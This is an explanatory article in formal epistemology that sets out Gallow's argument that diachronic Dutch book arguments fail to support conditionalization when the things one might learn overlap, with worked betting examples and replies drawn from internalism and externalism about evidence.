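# Gallow's objection to diachronic Dutch book arguments for conditionalization

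## How the Lewis–Teller betting argument supports conditionalization

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and asks how those degrees should change as evidence comes in. Its standard answer is a rule called conditionalization. Diachronic Dutch book arguments defend this rule on the grounds that anyone who plans to revise their beliefs differently will accept a series of bets, spread over time, that can lose them money but can't win them any. In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* (2019), J. Dmitri Gallow objected that this defense works only when the things you might learn exclude one another. When they don't, Gallow argued, the same kind of betting argument can count against conditionalization.

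Gallow objects to an argument by David Lewis. Lewis (1999) recalls in *Why conditionalize?* that he wrote it up as a course handout in 1972. He thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller saw the handout and published the argument in *Conditionalization and observation* (Teller 1973), crediting it entirely to Lewis. Lewis published the handout in 1999 because he thought Teller's version had left some readers wondering why you should conditionalize on exactly your total evidence.

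### Credences, prices and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Everyone in this debate assumes that a rational person's credences at any one time obey the axioms of probability, so your credences in rain and in no rain, for example, add up to 1. A credence also fixes the price you consider fair for a bet. A $1 bet on a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. In Alan Hájek's example, someone whose credence in heads is 1/2 values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The argument also makes the idealizing assumptions that you value money in proportion to its amount, are not averse to risk, and will take either side of a bet at the price you think fair.

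A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose you money whatever happens, even though your credences make each bet acceptable to you. Suppose you have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. You will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. You pay $1.20 in total and get back $1, so you lose 20 cents either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the use of such bets in defence of the probability axioms to Frank Ramsey. Lewis's argument applies the idea to changes of credence.

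The argument needs conditional bets. A bet on p conditional on e is an ordinary bet on p if e is true; if e is false, the seller refunds the price. Its fair price follows from your unconditional credences, because two unconditional bets together have the same payoffs. If the fair price of a $1 conditional bet is r, the two bets are a $1 bet on "p and e" and a bet that pays r if e is false, which supplies the refund. Where C(x) is your credence in x, the fair price of the pair is C(p and e) + r × C(not e), which must equal r. Solving for r gives C(p and e) / C(e), which is your credence in p given e, written C(p | e).

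Conditionalization is the rule that when you learn e, and nothing stronger, your new credence in p should be your old conditional credence C(p | e). So e must be your total evidence, the strongest proposition that your experience has made it rational to be certain of. Before the experience, you usually do not know what your total evidence will be. A learning scenario is the set of propositions that might, for all you know, turn out to be your total evidence. In the simplest learning scenarios, these propositions form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must be true.

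### Building the book

Suppose an object is either a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you give each possibility credence 1/3. You are about to learn its colour and nothing else, so your learning scenario is {green, blue}, which is a partition. Your credence that the object is spherical, given that it is green, is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, so conditionalization requires you to have credence 1/2 in "spherical" if you learn that the object is green. Suppose you plan to have credence 3/4 instead.

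Before you look, a bookie who knows your credences and your plan can buy from you, for $0.50, a $1 bet on "spherical" conditional on "green". You consider this price fair. If you then learn that the object is green, the bookie sells you a $1 bet on "spherical" for $0.75, which by then you also consider fair. The two bets cancel out, so you lose $0.25 whether or not the object is spherical. If the object is blue, the conditional bet is called off, the bookie doesn't offer the second bet, and you break even.

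That is already a diachronic Dutch book in Gallow's sense, because you can lose but cannot win. The bookie makes the loss certain by adding a side bet at the start, which costs 1/6 and pays 1/4 if the object is green. This bet is also fair, because your credence in "green" is 2/3, and 2/3 of 1/4 is 1/6.

| Your gain or loss | Green cube | Green sphere | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet, sold for 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
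| Bet on "spherical", bought for 3/4 after learning "green" | −3/4 | +1/4 | no bet |
| Side bet, bought for 1/6 | +1/12 | +1/12 | −1/6 |
| Total | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose the learning scenario is a partition, let e be any member of it, and let q be the credence in p that you plan to have on learning e. If q is greater than C(p | e), you sell the conditional bet for C(p | e) beforehand and buy the bet on p for q after learning e. You then lose q − C(p | e) if e is true and nothing if e is false. If you also buy, at its fair price, a side bet that pays q − C(p | e) if e is true, you lose (q − C(p | e)) × C(e) in every case.

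If q is too low, the bookie reverses the main bets. With a planned credence of 1/4 in the example, you would buy the conditional bet for 1/2 and, on learning "green", sell a bet on "spherical" for 1/4. You again lose 1/4 if the object is green, and the same side bet spreads the loss so that you lose whether or not the object is green.

### Why the bookie needs a strategy

A person can make a series of bets that adds up to a certain loss without being irrational. Gallow gives a simple example. You have credence 0.6 in p and pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on it. Evidence then lowers your credence in p to 0.4, so you pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on "not p". You now hold the same pair of bets as the person with the incoherent views about rain, and you will lose 20 cents for certain. Yet you have done nothing wrong, because you followed the evidence. The evidence might equally have raised your credence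 in p, and you would then have turned down the second bet. A bookie who knew no more than you did could not have told in advance whether the evidence would raise or lower your credence.

A strategy counts against you if the bookie could write it down at the outset, with an instruction for each thing you might learn, and if it loses you money in some cases and never wins you any. To write such a strategy, the bookie has to know what you might learn and how you would respond.

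So the argument applies to plans, or at least to settled dispositions, and not to someone who changes their mind. The blog post *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* gives this as a reason to state conditionalization as a rule about plans. Between now and next week, you might decide that your present credences were biased, or that they gave too little weight to how much a hypothesis would explain, and disown them. Your new credences will then not be your old ones conditionalized on what you learned in between, and it would be odd to call you irrational for that.

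Patrick Maher raised a different worry, that a person with a deviant plan would foresee the Dutch book and decline the opening bets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that declining does not help. If you refuse every bet offered before you look at the object, you still plan to have credence 3/4 in "spherical" if you learn "green", and the bookie can then sell you a bet on "spherical" for 3/4. By your present credences, that bet will be worth only 1/2 if the object is green. Your expected loss from refusing is therefore the overpayment of 1/4 times your credence of 2/3 in "green", or 1/6, which is what you would have lost by accepting. The bookie's threat to come back is also credible, because a bookie who starts with your credences and conditionalizes will expect to profit from the later sale whether or not you took the earlier bets.

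### Conditionalizers are safe in a partition

If every way of updating exposed you to a diachronic Dutch book, exposure wouldn't count against any of them. The argument therefore needs a converse. Skyrms proved in 1987 that when the learning scenario is a partition, you are not exposed to a diachronic Dutch book if your credences obey the probability axioms and you plan to conditionalize.

Skyrms's later paper contains a short version of the proof. Suppose you will conditionalize on the object's colour. Any bet on "spherical" that the bookie can sell you after you learn "green" will cost 1/2, and the bookie could get the same result, in every possibility, by selling you the conditional bet today for 1/2. The same goes for every other later bet. The bookie's strategy is therefore equivalent to a set of bets made today, all at prices you now think fair. Any finite collection of fair bets has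 an expected value of zero, so if it loses in some possibility to which you give positive credence, it has to win in another.

### What is wrong with being bookable

Lewis took the loss to show that your opinions are faulty, because you hold "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction." Most people will never meet such a bookie, and his argument does not rest on the danger of meeting one.

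In the example, there are two ways to get a $1 bet on "spherical" if the object is green, and nothing otherwise. You can buy the conditional bet now, at a price of 1/2 according to your present credences. Or you can follow a plan of buying a bet on "spherical" if you learn "green", at a price of 3/4 according to your updating rule. Since you will learn "green" exactly when the object is green, the conditional bet and the plan give you the same thing in every possibility. The bookie exploits only the difference between your two prices for it.

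This is a better diagnosis than "you might lose money", though the contradiction is not quite as blatant as holding incoherent credences at a single moment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, you do not yet hold the second valuation. You are only committed to holding it later. Whether that commitment is enough for inconsistency depends on whether your updating plans count as part of your present opinions, and it seems plausible that they do.

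In *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, McNamara and Zhang (2024) challenge the claim that the plan and the conditional bet always pay the same. After a fair die is rolled, your credence in "if it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2" should be 1/3. If you then learn that the die landed on an even number, that credence should apparently rise to 1, but conditionalization allows at most 2/3. McNamara and Zhang argue that bets on such "if" sentences need not satisfy Lewis's equivalence. They also argue that without this equivalence a more general rule avoids the Dutch book, and that on most theories of conditionals this rule agrees with conditionalization wherever no "if" sentences are involved.

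### How much the argument proves

Gallow sets the argument out in steps, which in the terms used here run:

1. In a learning scenario that is a partition, every updating rule other than conditionalization is open to a diachronic Dutch book.
2. In a learning scenario that is a partition, conditionalization is not.
3. Ideally rational people have an updating rule.
4. Ideally rational people are not open to diachronic Dutch books.
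5. So, in a learning scenario that is a partition, ideally rational people conditionalize.

The argument is valid. Lewis's bets establish step 1, and Skyrms's theorem establishes step 2. Step 2 keeps the other premises consistent, because if conditionalizers could also be Dutch booked, nobody could satisfy both steps 3 and 4. The argument fails without step 3, because a bookie can't plan a strategy that works against someone who picks new credences at random. Skyrms concedes that Lewis's proof does not show that you must have an updating rule at all.

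The conclusion is about partitions only. It does not follow that

6. ideally rational people always conditionalize.

To show that ideally rational people always conditionalize, the argument needs the further premise that they acquire evidence only in learning scenarios that are partitions. This premise could be false in two ways. First, your possibilities might be too coarse to include facts about what you learn. For example, they might settle whether a die lands odd or even but not whether you find out, in which case you have no learning scenario for the bookie to work with. Second, two of the things you could learn in a learning scenario might be compatible with each other.

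None of this would be a problem for Lewis or Teller if they had only ever wanted step 5, and Gallow reports that some people have defended them this way. The texts make that defence hard to sustain. Lewis meant the argument to cover "a severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence". Gallow takes this subject to be Lewis's picture of an ideally rational person, whose possible evidence always forms a partition because it describes their experience in full detail. In a 1981 paper, Lewis also called conditionalizing on one's total evidence a rational way to learn from experience, without restricting the claim to partitions.

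Teller's case is less direct. Gallow thinks the text does not settle how much Teller wanted the betting argument to prove on its own. But Teller's 1976 article offers at least three arguments for what it presents as a single rule, and Teller mentions what else you might have learned only in the betting argument. When Teller describes when reasonable people conditionalize, the description refers only to what you do learn.

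## What goes wrong when the possible pieces of evidence overlap

As in the first example, the object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and you have credence 1/3 in each. This time you will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical, and nothing stronger. A green sphere is both, so the learning scenario {green, spherical} is not a partition.

Overlap already prevents some of Lewis's Dutch books from guaranteeing a loss. Suppose someone plans to have credence 1/3 in "spherical" on learning "green", where conditionalization requires 1/2. When the only alternative was "blue", a bookie could sell them a $1 bet on "spherical" conditional on "green" for 50 cents, and buy it back for about 33 cents if they learned "green". With overlapping evidence, they might learn "spherical" even though the object is green. The bet then pays out without the bookie having bought it back,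 and the person wins 50 cents.

### A book against the conditionalizer

You are worse off if you do conditionalize. If you learn "green", you rule out the blue sphere, and if you learn "spherical", you rule out the green cube. Either way, your credence in "green sphere" rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so you can tell today that your price for a bet on "green sphere" will go up.

The bookie buys a $1 bet on "green sphere" from you today for $1/3 and sells you the same bet for $1/2 after you have learned something. The two bets cancel out, and you lose $1/6 whatever the object is and whatever you learn.

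The problem doesn't depend on the credences being thirds. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two things you might learn, and let o be the proposition that both are true. Your credence in o given e₁ is C(o) / C(e₁), which is greater than C(o) as long as C(o) is above zero and C(e₁) is below 1. The same holds for e₂. So learning either one raises your credence in o, and the bookie profits from the rise.

Hild (1998) had already argued, in *The Coherence Argument Against Conditionalization*, that the betting argument defeats the naive, universal version of the rule it was designed to justify. Hild targeted the combination of conditionalization with reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that your credence in a proposition should equal the credence you expect to have in it later. Gallow illustrates the clash with the same example, in which you start with credence 1/3 in each of the three possibilities. Since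 you know that your credence in the overlap will be 1/2, by reflection you should move to 1/2 now, with 1/4 in each of the other possibilities. But conditionalization will then raise your credence in the overlap to 2/3 whatever you learn, so you should move to 2/3 now, then to 4/5, and so on, doubling the odds each time. You can avoid this only by starting out certain that the object is a green sphere or certain that it isn't, and nothing you know supports either.

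### How much overlap it takes

Some learning scenarios with overlapping evidence are harmless to conditionalizers. Gallow gives a condition under which the book is available, called breathing room. Take a group of things you might learn that could all be true together, and make the group as large as possible, so that anything else you might learn is incompatible with their all being true. Let o be the proposition that every member of the group is true. Let b be the proposition that at least one member is true and that everything else you might learn is false. The group has breathing room if

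0 < C(o | b) < 1.

If you suppose that b is true, you are still unsure whether o is true. In the example, o is "green sphere" and b is "green or spherical". You are certain of b, so C(o | b) is 1/3.

Given breathing room, the bookie buys from you a bet on o conditional on b, at your current price of C(o | b). If you then learn a member of the group, the bookie sells the bet back to you at your new price, which is never lower and is higher for at least one member. If you learn something outside the group, b is false and the bet is called off. So you might lose money, but you can't make any. If every member of the group would raise your price, the bookie can add a side bet on b so that you lose in every case, as in Lewis's original Dutch book.

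We get a case without breathing room if you might also learn a third thing, that the object is not a green sphere. Any two of the three propositions can now be true together. But for the group {green, spherical}, b requires "not a green sphere" to be false, which leaves only the green sphere, so C(o | b) is 1. The other two pairs work the same way. A conditionalizer is safe here. Their credence in "green sphere" will go to 1/2 if they learn "green" or "spherical", and to 0 if they learn "not a green sphere". If they think they are equally likely to learn each of the three, these credences average out at the 1/3 they started with. Their price might fall, so the bookie can't count on a rise.

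### What the bookie has to know

A Dutch book doesn't show that you are irrational if the bookie has information you lack. In the green-or-spherical case, you will learn either "green" or "spherical", but not which of these was your total evidence. If you learned that too, your evidence would be stronger than the case allows. The bookie mustn't learn it either, so it is unclear how the bookie could know which bet to offer.

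Gallow answers that the bookie doesn't have to know what your total evidence is, any more than you do. To conditionalize, you only need to be disposed to adopt certain credences when your total evidence is "green" and others when it is "spherical". You can have this disposition without being able to tell which of these your total evidence is, just as you can be disposed to get a headache after eating MSG without being able to tell that you have eaten any. If we allow the bookie the same kind of disposition, to offer one bet when your total evidence is "green" and another when it is "spherical", then the bookie doesn't need any knowledge that you lack.

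That seems fair, but this case has a simpler answer. Your new price is 1/2 whichever you learn, so the bookie makes the same offer either way. Even when your two possible new prices differ, the bookie can offer the lower one. With two overlapping pieces of evidence, neither of them certain beforehand, the lower new price is still above the old one. Suppose your credences are 1/2 in the green cube, 1/4 in the green sphere and 1/4 in the blue sphere. Conditionalizing on "green" raises your credence in "green sphere" to 1/3, and conditionalizing on "spherical" raises it to 1/2. The bookie buys a bet on "green sphere" from you for 1/4 and later offers it back for 1/3. You will accept whichever you learned, since the bet looks either fair or cheap at that price, and you lose 1/12.

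The disposition reply is needed in other cases. Suppose you might learn either "green" or nothing. Your credence in "green" is 2/3, and it will either rise to 1 or stay at 2/3. A bookie who always offers the lower price will only break even. To make money, the bookie has to charge 1 when you have learned "green" and 2/3 when you have learned nothing, so the bookie's price has to depend on what you learned, just as your credence does.

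### Rules that escape

The Dutch book counts against conditionalization only if some other plan avoids one, and in the green-or-spherical case infinitely many plans do. We can write a plan as a pair of numbers: your credence in "green sphere" if you learn "green", and your credence in it if you learn "spherical". Conditionalization is the pair (1/2, 1/2).

Gallow finds the safe pairs by splitting the green sphere in two. Imagine that some fraction t of your credence in "green sphere" belongs to the possibility that the object is a green sphere and you learn "green", and the rest to the possibility that it is a green sphere and you learn "spherical". With the sphere split in this way, the two things that can happen to you exclude each other, and Skyrms's theorem for partitions applies. Someone who conditionalizes on these finer possibilities is safe, and so is anyone who would take the same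 bets on the object. Their new credences in "green sphere" are

t / (1 + t) on learning "green", and (1 − t) / (2 − t) on learning "spherical".

| t | Credence in "green sphere" on learning "green" | Credence in "green sphere" on learning "spherical" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/5 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3/4 | 3/7 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

As t goes from 0 to 1, the pairs trace a curve from (0, 1/2) to (1/2, 0). The endpoints suit only someone who is certain which of the two propositions they would learn from a green sphere. The curve passes through (1/3, 1/3), the plan to leave your credence in "green sphere" unchanged. It misses (1/2, 1/2), because a conditionalizer would have a credence of 1/2 after learning "green" only if t were 1, and after learning "spherical" only if t were 0.

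Statisticians have met the same problem. In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern show that if someone will receive one of two overlapping reports, conditioning on the content of the report can't be right for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1, however the sender chooses between them. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die. You will hear either that it landed between 1 and 4 or that it landed between 3 and 6, and if it landed on 3 or 4, the speaker picks one of the two reports at random. If you hear "between 1 and 4", conditioning on the content gives a 3 a probability of 1/4, but in the long run only 1/6 of the throws that produce this report are 3s.

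The listener in the die example knows which report they heard, and can condition on having heard it. In Gallow's case you don't learn the corresponding fact, but you might still have had a credence about it beforehand. How many plans are safe depends on whether the bookie can bet with you on that fact. If the bets are only about the object, every plan on the curve is safe. If you have a definite credence about which lesson you would learn from a green sphere, and the bookie can bet with you on that too, then t has a fixed value and only one plan on the curve is safe. That plan is the one given by auto-epistemic conditionalization, the rule of conditionalizing on what your total evidence is. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, credits Hild with showing that Lewis's theorem does not extend to cases like this, and writes that only one plan avoids exploitation there. That claim is compatible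 with the whole curve being safe when the bets are only about the object, because it concerns the larger set of bets.

If the bets are only about the object, it is rather easy to avoid exploitation. Suppose someone has also tossed a fair coin, which you think has nothing to do with the object's shape or colour. You could plan to have credence 3/5 in heads if you learn "green" and 2/5 if you learn "spherical", and no bookie could exploit you. Those credences would make sense if the coin affected what people learn about green spheres. You may have no reason to think it does, but the betting argument doesn't rule out your plan.

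### Three people in a queue

Gallow's main argument is against a reply that a defender of conditionalization could make while accepting all this. The reply is that Lewis's argument supports the rule in general, because it shows that you should conditionalize when your learning scenario is a partition.

You are queuing to enter a room in a psychology experiment. The room contains an object that is green or blue and cubical or spherical, but not both blue and cubical. Either the room is lit and you will see the object's colour but not its shape, or it is dark and you will feel its shape. Everyone in the queue will learn the same thing. A truthful friend comes out and tells you one of three things, and Gallow gives a name to the version of you that hears each:

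- A hears "You will learn that it's green or that it's blue."
- B hears "You will learn that it's green or that it's spherical."
- Γ (gamma) hears "You will learn that it's cubical or that it's spherical."

Suppose that all three now have credence 1/3 in each kind of object. Gallow asks whether two principles can both be true of them. The first is that the right new credence in p, on learning e, depends only on your old credences in "p and e" and in e. The second is premise 4 of the betting argument, that rational people are not open to diachronic Dutch books.

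A's learning scenario is {green, blue}, a partition. To avoid a Dutch book, A must conditionalize, and so must have credence 1/2 in "green sphere" on learning "green". B has the same prior credences as A and might also learn "green". If prior credences and evidence alone determine how to update, B must then have credence 1/2 too. Γ's learning scenario is {cubical, spherical}, also a partition, so Γ must have credence 1/2 in "green sphere" on learning "spherical", and by the same reasoning so must B. But then B will move to 1/2 whether the evidence is "green" or "spherical", and a bookie can take 1/6 from B for certain. So B is not updating rationally, and the two principles contradict each other.

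B alone is enough to show that conditionalization conflicts with the ban on Dutch books. Adding A and Γ shows that no other rule based only on priors and evidence would protect B. Any such rule would have to treat B like A on learning "green" and like Γ on learning "spherical", which exposes B to a Dutch book. The defender's inference from "conditionalize in partitions" to "conditionalize" fails for the same reason. It assumes that the same priors and the same evidence call for the same response, and this assumption is inconsistent with the premise about Dutch books.

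### Does the friend's announcement change anything?

The argument supposed that all three people have credences of 1/3 after hearing their friend. If they also started with credences of 1/3, this is doubtful for B. Suppose that a lit room and a dark room are equally likely, whatever the object is. B's announcement is true in either kind of room if the object is a green sphere, but only in a lit room if it is a green cube, and only in a dark room if it is a blue sphere. After hearing it, B should therefore have a credence of 1/2 in the green sphere and 1/4 in each of the other two. A and Γ do not have this problem, because their announcements amount to "the room is lit" and "the room is dark".

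The repair is to give B different initial credences. Suppose B starts with a credence of 2/5 in the green cube, 1/5 in the green sphere and 2/5 in the blue sphere. The announcement halves the weights of the green cube and the blue sphere and leaves the green sphere's unchanged. All three weights are then 1/5, so B ends up with a credence of 1/3 in each.

Gallow can do this because the argument doesn't need A, B and Γ to be versions of one person. The principle that priors and evidence settle how to update is supposed to hold for everyone, so it covers any three people whose credences match just before they enter the room, however they formed those credences. One suitable trio is enough for a contradiction. B need not have started from an eccentric opinion, either. For example, B might know that the psychologist drew the object at random from a box of two green cubes, one green sphere and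 two blue spheres, while A and Γ know that their object came from a box with one of each.

### Whether it matters what else you might have learned

Gallow traces the contradiction to a disagreement about whether the right response to a piece of evidence can depend on what you might have learned instead. It can on a contrastive view of evidential import, but not on a noncontrastive one. Conditionalization is noncontrastive because C(p | e) depends only on your prior credences in "p and e" and in e, not on the other members of the learning scenario. The ban on Dutch books, applied to both A and B, is contrastive. If you might have learned "blue" instead, learning "green" must raise your credence in "green sphere" to 1/2. If you might have learned "spherical" instead, learning "green" may leave that credence at 1/3, and must do so if the two possible lessons in B are treated alike.

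The contrastive view matches how people already reason about the Monty Hall puzzle, though it can sound odd because facts about what didn't happen to you seem irrelevant to what your evidence supports. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, gives a version with a ball under one of three cups. You guess cup 2, and Bonnie, who knows where the ball is, will show you that one of the other cups is empty. Whichever she picks, conditionalizing on "it's not under that cup" raises your credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. But if you take into account which cup she chose to show you, and have no reason to think she favours either, your credence should stay at 1/3. A credence of 1/2 would have been correct if you had picked up cup 1 yourself, at the risk of finding the ball, and found it empty. A noncontrastivist will answer that you learn more from Bonnie than that a cup is empty, and that B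 would likewise notice how they learned what they learned.

Gallow concludes that the betting argument for conditionalization is "not merely limited in scope; it is invalid". This applies to the argument for the universal rule. B's case does not affect the restricted argument, and A and Γ must still conditionalize to avoid Dutch books. But if a person like B is possible, the premises not only fail to support the universal rule but contradict it, because premise 4 implies that B must not follow it. The objection therefore depends on whether someone can learn "green" without also learning that "green" was their total evidence.

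## Can the overlap be ruled out?

A defender of the betting argument can reply that nobody is ever in B's position, because the things a rational person might learn always exclude one another. Every learning scenario would then be a partition, so Gallow's Dutch book against the conditionalizer could never be constructed. Defenders have supported this claim either by counting more detail as part of the evidence or by holding that you always learn what your evidence is.

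### Evidence as a full description of experience

Lewis assumed that your evidence describes your experience in full detail. Gallow replies that people don't learn this much. When you look at the night sky, you may learn that Orion is visible and the Big Dipper isn't, but you don't learn that there are 1,157 stars in your visual field.

More detail alone wouldn't rule out the overlap. One person might hear nothing, while another has exactly the same sights, tastes and smells but also hears a sound. A full list of the first person's experiences is also true of the second person, so the two descriptions are compatible. The first description excludes the second only if it ends with a "that's all" clause.

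Lewis's wording in *Probabilities of Conditionals II* comes close to supplying a reason to rule out the overlap. The evidence propositions characterize, as specifically as possible, the total evidence available to a person at a time. Such propositions exclude one another, since nobody has two different bodies of total evidence at once. But this is also true for B, because "B's total evidence is 'green'" and "B's total evidence is 'spherical'" can't both be true. The dispute is over whether B learns one of those propositions or learns only "green" or only "spherical".

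Lewis had an idealized subject in mind, and a perfect observer might see every star. Gallow answers that such an observer is a bad model for someone with less evidence. If you became certain that there were 1,157 stars without counting them, you would be irrational even if the number were right. Replying that a rational person would have collected more evidence doesn't help. In a case Gallow takes from Lara Buchak, a man decides not to open an envelope that he knows contains evidence either that his wife has been faithful or that she has cheated on him. Maybe he should open it, but as long as he doesn't, he has no reason to become more confident either way. Gallow's answer seems right, because people often know that they will miss some of what is in front of them, and a theory of updating should cover such cases.

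### Learning how you learned

It is natural to think B would notice whether they were seeing the object or feeling it. Internalism about evidence is the more general claim that your total evidence always includes the fact that it is your total evidence. Externalism about evidence is the denial of that claim.

If internalism is true, B is safe. Suppose B thinks that, if the object is a green sphere, sight and touch are equally likely. B's credence of 1/3 in "green sphere" then divides evenly:

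| | B sees green | B feels a sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Green cube | 1/3 | 0 |
| Green sphere | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 1/3 |

Conditionalizing on "I saw green" gives "green sphere" a credence of 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, and conditionalizing on "I felt a sphere" also gives 1/3. So B follows the safe plan of leaving that credence unchanged.

The same defence works in every case, because internalism is equivalent to the claim that every learning scenario is a partition. Gallow states this equivalence on the assumption that evidence is always true. In the proof, Te means "e is your total evidence". In any learning scenario, exactly one of the propositions Te₁, Te₂ and so on is true. Since evidence is true, Te entails e.

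Suppose internalism holds. When e is your total evidence, your evidence includes Te. Since e is the strongest proposition in your evidence, e entails Te. So e and Te are equivalent, and because the propositions about total evidence are mutually exclusive, the possible pieces of evidence are too.

Suppose instead that every learning scenario is a partition. If e is true, the other members are false, so none of them is your total evidence. Some member must be your total evidence, so it is e. Therefore e entails Te, and whenever you learn e, your evidence includes Te.

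### The unmarked clock

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has a well-known argument against internalism. You catch a brief glimpse of a distant clock with a single hand and no markings. In the version that Gallow gives, with numbers added here, the following three claims can't all be true:

1. The strongest thing you learn about the hand's position is that it is somewhere from 10 to 20 minutes past, endpoints included.
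2. You have evidence that, if the hand is exactly at 20, then you don't have evidence that it is no further than 20.
3. Whenever you have evidence for something, you have evidence that you have it.

The second claim reflects your knowledge that your eyesight isn't good enough to rule out every position even slightly beyond the true one. It is equivalent to saying you have evidence that, if you have evidence that the hand is no further than 20, then it isn't at 20. By the first claim, you have evidence that it is no further than 20, and by the third, you have evidence that you have this evidence. So you have evidence that the hand isn't at 20, which is more than the first claim allows you to have learned.

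Williamson gives up the third claim, known as the positive access principle. Internalism entails this principle, so he must give up internalism too. Adding that you also learned how the clock looked, or what you guessed about it, isn't enough to avoid the problem because, as Gallow points out, the first claim only limits what you learn about the hand.

Robert Stalnaker and Bernhard Salow keep positive access and reject the second claim, although Gallow notes that Stalnaker discusses rational belief rather than evidence. To see how this could work, suppose you always guess where the hand is, and you are certain beforehand that your guess will be within 5 minutes of its true position. If you guess 15, you learn that you guessed 15 and that the hand is between 10 and 20. You learn exactly this even if the hand is at 20, so the second claim is false. Since you can't make two different guesses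 at once, your possible evidence forms a partition.

The weak point of this model is its assumption that you are certain of the 5-minute limit. If your guess might be 6 minutes out, guessing 15 doesn't rule out 21. An internalist can accept that and hold that a glimpse makes some positions more probable than others without excluding any. With this reply, the clock example doesn't refute internalism outright, but the internalist has to give up the first claim as well and accept that people learn much less from looking at clocks than they suppose.

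Gallow also uses false memory against the internalist. Suppose someone has tampered with your memory, and you seem to remember p although p is false. You can't rule out that your memory is working normally, in which case p would still be part of your evidence. So you can't rule out having p as evidence, even though p is false. Internalism doesn't allow this if evidence must be true. The internalist can reply that memory only ever gives you evidence that you seem to remember p. Gallow objects that conditionalizing on p would then leave you overconfident a minute later, once p was no longer part of your evidence. The objection is fair, but conditionalization makes certainties permanent, so anyone who thinks a rational person can forget things already has trouble with it.

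### Noticing your own credences

In simpler cases the internalist has a very good reply, as Gallow shows with a game called "sneak peek". Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups and shuffles them. While your accomplice distracts her, you will try to look under the nearest cup, but you don't know which cup that will be or whether you will succeed. You might learn where the ball is, or only that a particular cup is empty, or nothing. These possible discoveries overlap, since "it's not under cup 1" and "it's not under cup 2" are both true if the ball is under cup 3.

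The internalist answers that these are only the strongest things you might learn *about the ball*. You will also learn how your own credences have changed, and you can't have become certain only that cup 1 is empty and also certain only that cup 2 is empty. When this introspective evidence is included, the strongest things you might learn form a partition.

Leaving out introspective evidence has odd results. Suppose you start out thinking that the seven possible changes to your credences are equally likely. You then find cup 1 empty and conditionalize only on "the ball is not under cup 1". Your credence that you made this change will be only 3/14. Your credence that you have become certain where the ball is will be 3/7, even though you divide your credence equally between cups 2 and 3. Gallow grants that most externalists would allow you some introspective evidence here, and expects the real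 counterexamples to be more complicated.

Introspection would rescue B too, who only has to notice whether they have become certain of "green" or of "spherical". But to rule out overlap, the internalist needs rational people to be certain in advance that they will always notice such things. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Michael Rescorla argues that introspection is fallible and that a rational person can be unsure of their own credences. One of his examples is a defence attorney who is confident that a client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident. B's task is much easier than knowing a credence to many decimal places, so the chance of a mistake may be tiny, but it isn't obvious that B has to treat it as zero.

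If externalism is true, you may have to be uncertain whether your credences will fit your evidence. If you were certain that they would, and certain what your credences were, you could often work out what your evidence was. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, notes that some philosophers take every externalist case to involve evidence that you don't respond rationally to your evidence. He finds the connection puzzling at first but thinks it makes sense. An externalist can avoid this consequence by saying that you may be unsure what your credences are.

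A defender who uses a theory of evidence to rule out overlap faces a further problem. Even if internalism is true, someone who rationally doubts it may think they could learn "green" and nothing more. That person's learning scenario contains overlapping evidence, whatever they go on to learn. So, as Gallow observes, the defender also has to show that ideally rational people are certain of the right theory. That is hard to show when philosophers who have thought carefully about evidence disagree about it.

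### Learning outside a learning scenario

Gallow's fallback is that if learning scenarios are always partitions, as the internalist claims, then people do some of their learning outside any learning scenario. Suppose you think that you might learn the object's colour or might learn nothing, and this doesn't count as a learning scenario. You could still go on to learn the colour. The betting argument wouldn't settle how you should respond, because the bookie's strategy starts from a list of the things you might learn.

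Gallow illustrates this with the friend's announcements to the people in the queue. The friend can truthfully tell someone who will see green either "you will learn that it's green or that it's blue" or "you will learn that it's green or that it's spherical". The announcements are compatible, so either they make up an overlapping learning scenario or people learn them outside any learning scenario.

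This example shouldn't worry the internalist much. Anyone who hears an announcement also learns which announcement they heard, so if the friend makes only one, the possibilities are mutually exclusive again. The fallback has more force when you learn something you hadn't foreseen. Few people waiting for an experiment have considered that a friend might tell them what they will learn. Without credences about that possibility, they have no plan for the bookie to exploit. The defender can keep all the premises of the betting argument in this case, but needs another reason to think people should conditionalize on surprises.

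### Evidence short of certainty

Sometimes an experience changes your credences without making you certain of anything new. Suppose you glimpse the object in dim light, and your credence in "green" should rise from 2/3 to 5/6. For such cases Richard Jeffrey proposed the rule now called Jeffrey conditionalization. If experience moves your credences in the members of a partition e₁, …, eₙ to new values x₁, …, xₙ, your new credence in p should be

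C(p | e₁) × x₁ + … + C(p | eₙ) × xₙ.

In the example, your credence in "green sphere" is 1/2 given "green" and 0 given "blue", so it should rise from 1/3 to 1/2 × 5/6, or 5/12.

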